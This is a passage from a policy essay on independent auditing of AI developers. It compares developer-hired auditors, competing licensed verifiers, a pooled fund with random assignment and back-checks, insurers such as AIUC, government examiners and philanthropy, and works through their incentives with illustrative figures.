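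An existing rule from medicine could also close the gap on competitors. Two American heart associations treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant to a guideline if the company makes a rival product. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator partly owned by a developer's rival could supply test results and leave the conclusion to others.

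Donors are harder to deal with because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, and a charity's investments can change every week. The evaluator could still ask its largest donors whether they hold substantial stakes in AI companies, and publish the answers.

Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1 after people involved in it sent him the standard in response to an earlier post about the AI Evaluator Forum's ties to the AI industry. The Forum's September letter had already called AEF-1 one example of suitable terms and said that "far more work will be necessary". The letter concedes that the standard is incomplete but doesn't answer the specific objections.

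Nearly every evaluator of unreleased models wants to be invited back, so no checklist question can remove that incentive. AEF-1 could include a question about whether the evaluator and developer are discussing further work, as Transluce and OpenAI were when their pilot began. The Forum's letter goes further and asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. It specifies protections against lawsuits and loss of funding, but doesn't say how to protect an evaluator whose access the developer declines to renew. A developer can always give another reason for not renewing access.

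## Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever hires it. Developers nearly always do the hiring now, but an industry fund, an insurer, a government or a philanthropist could do it instead. The best evidence supports a fund that assigns auditors to developers, with a second team re-checking some of their work. Licensing competing verifiers is riskier because the developer still chooses among them. Insurance could make assessments of ordinary risks more accurate, but insurers have little reason to assess the risk of a catastrophe that would cost more than their total assets.

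### The developer hires, under restrictions

Most existing rules let the developer hire its own auditor and forbid certain ties between them. This is the easiest design to start because it needs no new institution, and the developer can pick a team that understands its systems. The best evidence for it comes from company auditing in the United States, where outside inspection of audit firms improved audits even though companies kept paying their auditors. But nobody inspects AI auditors, so copying only the restrictions would leave out the inspections that worked best.

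Accounting's limit on how much income can come from one client would also be hard for AI auditors to meet. Suppose an auditor's only income is $3 million a year from each of five AI developers. Each developer supplies 20% of its income, above the 15% limit in the accountants' international ethics code. To meet the limit and keep all five clients, the auditor would need a total income of $20 million, with a quarter of it coming from other clients, such as banks that want their chatbots tested. Consulting for the same five developers would only make the auditor more dependent on them.

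The main weakness is that a developer can replace an auditor that criticises it. An auditor that owns no shares, charges a flat fee and stays below the 15% limit could still lose $3 million a year by writing an unwelcome report.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

Under the second design, private bodies need a government licence to assess developers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a version in which the government sets required results, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which chooses its own methods. The government checks whether the regulators achieve those results.

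Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while standards written by industry lack democratic control. They expect competition among private regulators to produce better methods of oversight, though they accept that this model won't suit every situation. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a voluntary version, in which developers would seek assessment by IVOs to earn a trusted mark and more legal certainty. Fathom takes money from philanthropists and refuses corporate donations. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision.

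In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that this design repeats the mistake of the credit rating agencies. He argues that IVOs competing for developers' business will become lenient, and that the threat of losing a licence won't stop them. To catch a lenient IVO, officials would have to second-guess its technical judgments, but IVOs are used because officials lack that expertise.

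Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, is more optimistic. He expects IVOs to compete on their records, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer can want a fast, competent and inexpensive verifier and still prefer a lenient one. King also relies on the government to revoke the licences of IVOs that do biased or shoddy work.

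Officials could judge an IVO by results if the failures were common, for instance by counting fraudulent transactions. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a strict IVO keeps the chance of a catastrophe at each of its two clients to 1% a year, while a lenient IVO allows 3%. After five years, the strict IVO has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 74% chance.

Legal protection for certified developers would make lenient auditors more valuable to them. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Connecticut's more cautious pilot allows up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates can help a company in court but don't fully protect it.

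### A pooled fund that assigns auditors

Under a pooled fund, developers would no longer choose or directly pay their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels the paper cites. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose qualified assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between developers and have a protected way to report interference.

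The best evidence for this design is the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and back-checks made pollution auditors report much more truthfully. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify random selection, but choosing assessors at random would make it harder for developers to lobby the fund for a lenient one.

The fund would be small compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in embedded evaluation over five years. But Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture directly, so at least one developer has a reason to join.

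A voluntary fund could become dependent on its contributors. If four developers each pay $25 million a year, one that dislikes its audit can cut the budget by a quarter by leaving. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but the Forum's members are the developers whose audits the fund would pay for. Contributors should therefore pay several years in advance and have no vote on individual assignments.

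### How back-checks and random assignment work together

In the earlier example, hiding a flaw was worth $5 million to the auditor. Exposure would cost the auditor $40 million, so the chance of exposure had to reach 12.5% to deter it from hiding the flaw. Suppose a second team now re-checks a random 20% of audits and catches 75% of the flaws that auditors hid in them. The chance of exposure is then 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%, so hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $6 million, $1 million more than the auditor would gain.

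That margin is thin: if the second team caught only 60% of hidden flaws, the chance of exposure would fall to 12% and hiding them would be profitable again. A small evaluator might also have much less than $40 million to lose.

Random assignment makes the margin much larger by reducing what the auditor gains from silence. The $5 million came from a 50-point increase in the chance of losing a client worth $10 million. Suppose that under random assignment an angry developer can still complain to the fund, but this raises the auditor's chance of losing the same amount of future work by only 5 points. Silence is then worth $500,000. The table shows the chance of exposure needed to deter the auditor:

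| Who chooses the auditor? | Value of hiding the flaw | If exposure costs $40 million | If exposure costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 million | 12.5% | 50% |
| Random draw | $0.5 million | 1.25% | 5% |

If back-checks carry a 15% chance of exposure, choosing auditors by random draw deters even the small auditor by a wide margin. When the developer chooses the auditor, the same back-checks barely deter the large auditor and don't deter the small one.

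Random assignment also discourages auditors from softening findings, which back-checks may not catch. In the earlier example, calling a serious flaw "limited" was worth $3 million and had an expected cost of only $1.2 million. If random assignment cuts the benefit by the same nine-tenths, softening is worth $300,000, which is less than its expected cost.

These sums cover only the fear of losing work. An auditor who wants a job at the developer, or who sincerely believes the flaw is minor, could still be lenient.

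### Insurers that must pay for mistakes

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays when its judgment is wrong. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. Policies would normally last a year, and a large change, such as a new frontier training run, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk.

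Insurers have helped make other technologies safer. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and American car insurers pay for crash-prevention ratings. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies. Weil thinks this arrangement works for electrical goods because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI system can harm people who never chose to use it, so customers put less pressure on its developer.

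*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives an example of insurers judging a new risk well. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer, even though they had very little data. Trout works for an AI insurance startup but did the research before joining it.

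An insurer wants to avoid claims, which isn't always the same as avoiding harm. Trout describes cases in which cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might likewise prefer its auditor not to write down a weakness. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

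Developers could also shop around for insurance. If five honest insurers make different estimates of the same risk, the developer will probably buy from the one with the lowest estimate. But an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, unlike a lenient auditor.

### AIUC sells the test and the policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup where Trout works, already combines standards, audits and insurance. It focuses on AI agents that businesses sell to other businesses, such as customer service systems. Its AIUC-1 standard has about 50 requirements. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), companies with better audit results get better insurance terms. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the first policy, with the AI voice company ElevenLabs,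 covered false answers that cause financial loss, as well as data leaks.

AIUC does several jobs that other industries usually separate. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the audit firms and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate picks the audit firm that reviews its documents and controls. The company also decides which of its agents to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent".

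The audit firms have begun to compete. Schellman was the first firm AIUC approved, Sensiba has provisional approval, and BSI also sells the audit. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest because it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them. That keeps it from auditing its own advice, but a client that dislikes its audit can still hire a competitor next year.

AIUC's founders respond to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host has invested in the company. They say insurance gives AIUC a financial reason to keep its standards high. Established insurers carry the risk and pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so AIUC earns little or nothing if claims are large.

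This gives AIUC a smaller stake than the insurer has. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 for certifying an agent and another $50,000 if the related policy makes a profit. It risks the $50,000 if it passes a dangerous agent, but may lose the customer and the whole $150,000 if it refuses. The insurer could lose far more, since AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If AIUC certifies an agent but doesn't insure it, AIUC has no underwriting profit at stake.

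The stronger restraint on AIUC is probably its need to keep the insurers' trust. Its founders say that after large losses, insurers would stop working with it and it would go out of business. Rating agencies made a similar argument about their reputations, but insurers can punish mistakes more easily than most bond investors could, because they see every claim and can withdraw their backing. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a more direct approach by another startup, Harbor, which plans to monitor companies' AI agents and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

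AIUC's approach suits harms that its customers already worry about. A bank that buys a customer service agent will suffer if the agent leaks account details, so it wants an honest test. The founders say that the success rate of their first round of attacks is sometimes as high as 25%, and that fixes can often cut such rates by 90%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the tests find real flaws. New attacks may still get through.

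Harm to outsiders gets less attention. One founder said the most disputed part of the standard was whether to test for wider dangers, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, because individual customers may not see these as their problem. Zeltser warns that companies can meet some requirements in the standard's safety and society sections with documents alone.

AIUC would face a more obvious conflict if it began certifying frontier models, which its founders say their approach could cover. Its chief executive used to work at Anthropic, one of Anthropic's co-founders invested in AIUC, and Anthropic's deputy security chief helps shape the standard.

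### Losses larger than the insurer

An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to measure the part of a catastrophe that it could never pay for. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion covers a developer that has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident and a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe:

| | Average yearly cost to victims | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
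|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $500 million | $5 million |

The insurer has good reason to study the accident. But if the developer doubled its risk of catastrophe, victims would face another $500 million a year in expected losses and the insurer only another $5 million. Weil accepts this limit and says an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme risks than a paid auditor does. He expects insurance to reduce these risks indirectly, because security and monitoring that prevent ordinary accidents also help prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for model theft, but less so for a danger that has never caused a small accident.

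Insurers may face many claims at once, even if they could pay each one separately. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It can expect about $10 million in claims in a typical year. But if all 1,000 customers rely on the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of this problem because so few companies supply the underlying models. It argues that insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

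For now, insurers are mostly becoming more cautious. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes new policies that fill gaps for small and medium-sized businesses as standard policies exclude AI.

Two proposals could raise more money to cover larger losses. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Neither could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion by an estimate that Weil and Trout both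 cite.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers would insure one another, so each would have a reason to want strict checks on its competitors. Without a mutual, he expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. A law that made insurance compulsory would have to forbid this, or a developer could pay premiums to itself and avoid any outside judgment.

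Compulsory insurance would also let insurers stop a developer from operating. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that Iranian oil exports plummeted when tankers lost the insurance they needed to enter most major ports. Weil sees it as a success if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. A government that wants its AI industry to grow might instead lower the required cover or take over the risk itself.

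### Government examiners

A developer can't dismiss a government examiner, and an examiner with legal powers can return without the developer's invitation. The most relevant evidence is the success of the US regulator that inspects company auditors, though it reviews audits rather than conducting them. Bank examiners are a closer model, but their record is mixed. Federal Reserve examiners found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but the Fed later admitted that its examiners had done too little to make the bank fix them.

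Governments have their own interests in AI because they buy AI systems, want investment from AI companies and compete with other countries. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. One part of the government was therefore testing Anthropic's models while another was seeking the company's help.

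In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI compares American models with foreign ones, and its duties include resisting foreign rules that it considers unnecessarily burdensome for American technology. Its main finding about DeepSeek was probably right, but readers should be more cautious if CAISI reassures them about an American model or criticises a Chinese one on evidence that they can't check.

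These pressures can make an assessment too lenient or too harsh. A ministry that wants growth may overlook a flaw in a domestic model, while one that dislikes a particular company may exaggerate a flaw in that company's model. Replacing an institute's leaders after an election could also change which risks it tests for, even if no one alters a result.

Both institutes also have limited powers and staff. Neither was set up with a legal right to demand access to models, so both have relied on developers' cooperation, much as METR does. King says that CAISI still lacks the authority to regulate. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, less than a third of what the American accounting regulator was allowed to spend in 2026. Developers can also pay much more than the civil service. Some of the best-qualified examiners come from the companies they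 test. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute.

King would use CAISI to develop shared testing methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. That division makes sense, because an institute that promotes American AI shouldn't also decide whether an American model is safe. Anthropic's chief executive wants stronger powers, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. If governments could block a model's release, they would need to protect examiners from political orders by giving them fixed terms and their own budget and requiring them to publish their reasons.

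### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for work that no developer, insurer or government wants. METR, which is funded by donations, has criticised Anthropic's risk reports despite needing the company's permission to access its models. Donors can also support research into new tests, which benefits every evaluator and so is hard to sell to any one client.

Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small for the amount of assessment that governments now want. Donors also can't make a developer give auditors access, and some have investments in AI companies or strong opinions about AI's dangers. Philanthropy is therefore better suited to funding second opinions and independent watchdogs than legally required annual audits.

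### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires under restrictions | Developer | Developer | Outside inspection improved American company audits | The developer can replace a critic |
| Competing IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Little direct evidence, and competition did not clearly improve credit ratings | Developers can look for the most lenient IVO |
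| Pooled fund | Fund, preferably by random draw | All participating developers | The Gujarat experiment | Contributors may control the fund or leave it |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Nuclear, electrical and car insurance | Insurers ignore losses beyond their capital |
| Government examiners | Government | Taxpayers or a charge on developers | Inspection of company auditors | Political pressure and too few staff |
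| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator | Donors | METR's criticism of Anthropic | No right of access and no guarantee of lasting money |

### Practical objections

**There are too few experts.** Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that large companies seeking an AI evaluator tend to call one of a few well-known names. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says outsiders can't tell which firms can do the work. A random draw among firms that nobody has vetted would be worse than letting the developer choose carefully. But the shortage affects every design, and a fund that guaranteed several years of work would give new evaluators a reason to train staff. In the meantime, the fund could borrow specialists from universities for back-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

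**Random assignment could produce poor matches.** To avoid this, the fund should first list the teams qualified for each subject, remove those with conflicts of interest, and draw only from the rest. If four teams can test for sabotage and one of them is negotiating a contract with the developer, the fund would draw from the other three. The developer should be able to object to a team because of a conflict or a lack of skill, but not to reject one without giving a reason. If it could reject two of the three, it would in effect choose its auditor. Assignments could last two or three years, so a team has time to use what it learns.

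If only one team is qualified, a random draw is impossible. The fund can still choose and pay that team, so the team knows that the developer has no say in its next assignment. People from a neighbouring field would have to do the back-checks, and they could at least confirm that the team ran the tests it described.

A second team means more people who could leak a developer's secrets, such as a model's weights or training methods. To reduce this risk, Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure testing environments and encrypted analysis. A simpler option is for the second team to read the evidence on the developer's premises. A second team could have checked METR's November conclusions about Anthropic this way. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditors, but they would not have to rely on a single team.

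**Extra checks cost money.** If a back-check costs half as much as an audit and a fifth of audits get one, checking adds 10% to the bill, or $5 million on an auditing budget of $50 million. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, a company would contribute $1 for every $2,000 of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the leading developers could afford. Smaller companies might not be able to, which is a good reason to limit compulsory audits to the largest.

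Audits' demands on a developer's limited staff may be a bigger burden than the fees, because engineers who are answering auditors' questions can't fix security flaws at the same time. The fund could reduce this burden by having auditors share basic facts about a developer's systems while keeping their conclusions separate.

**There is no agreed standard for a good result.** Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps define what "good" means in every project. Clients know their products, so their help can be valuable, but it could also let them set an easy test before the auditor reports anything. Restrictions on shares or fees would not prevent this. The fund, or a government institute such as CAISI, should choose the test and the passing score before the auditor starts.

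Some questions will still have no passing score. For these questions, an auditor should report the facts separately from its opinion. A second team can check the facts, so the fund can pay for accuracy on them. On matters of judgment, the fund should publish a second opinion beside the first and pay both teams the same whether or not they agree.

### What to combine, and what needs a law

Several of these designs could be combined because they correct different weaknesses. A pooled fund could assign and pay the auditors, while a government inspector with the power to read confidential evidence checks a random sample of their work. IVOs could keep their licences but would receive clients from the fund instead of competing for them. Legislators could add this change to the FRONTIER Act and keep its other rules for IVOs.

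Insurers could use the assigned auditors' reports to set their prices. According to an essay published by Fortune (2026), independent verification would make such an insurance market possible. Insurers should also be free to pay for their own tests, since their money is at risk. If an insurer charges far more than an auditor's favourable report would justify, the fund has a reason to order a back-check. Government examiners would still have to assess the catastrophic risks that premiums don't reflect, and philanthropists could support critics of the whole arrangement.

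Some combinations would bring back the old conflicts. An insurer shouldn't also sell the certificate that a developer needs in order to operate, unless it must insure everything it certifies. The fund's budget shouldn't depend on developers choosing to contribute each year. And if a government promised certified developers protection from lawsuits, the insurer would have fewer claims to pay and so less reason to be careful.

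Developers could start much of this without a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI each already work with several outside evaluators, including METR. Each company could give an independent nonprofit three years of funding and let it choose among evaluators that have passed the company's security checks. The contract could forbid the company from ending an evaluator's access because of the evaluator's conclusions. It could also let a second evaluator read the evidence behind a random sample of findings, and require the company to publish the name of every evaluator it hired.

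Customers and insurers could encourage developers to let someone else choose their auditors by giving those auditors' reports more weight. For example, a bank buying an AI agent could ask for an AIUC-1 certificate based on an audit by a firm that AIUC drew at random from its approved list. AIUC could introduce random selection itself, although developers seeking certification might at first prefer a certificate that let them choose the auditor.

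A voluntary fund can't cover a developer that refuses to join, and the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Governments would need legislation to make those companies contribute, give examiners a right of access, require insurance or stop the release of a model. They could base the first such law on an existing fund, which would already have a list of qualified auditors and some experience of how often the second team disagreed with the first.
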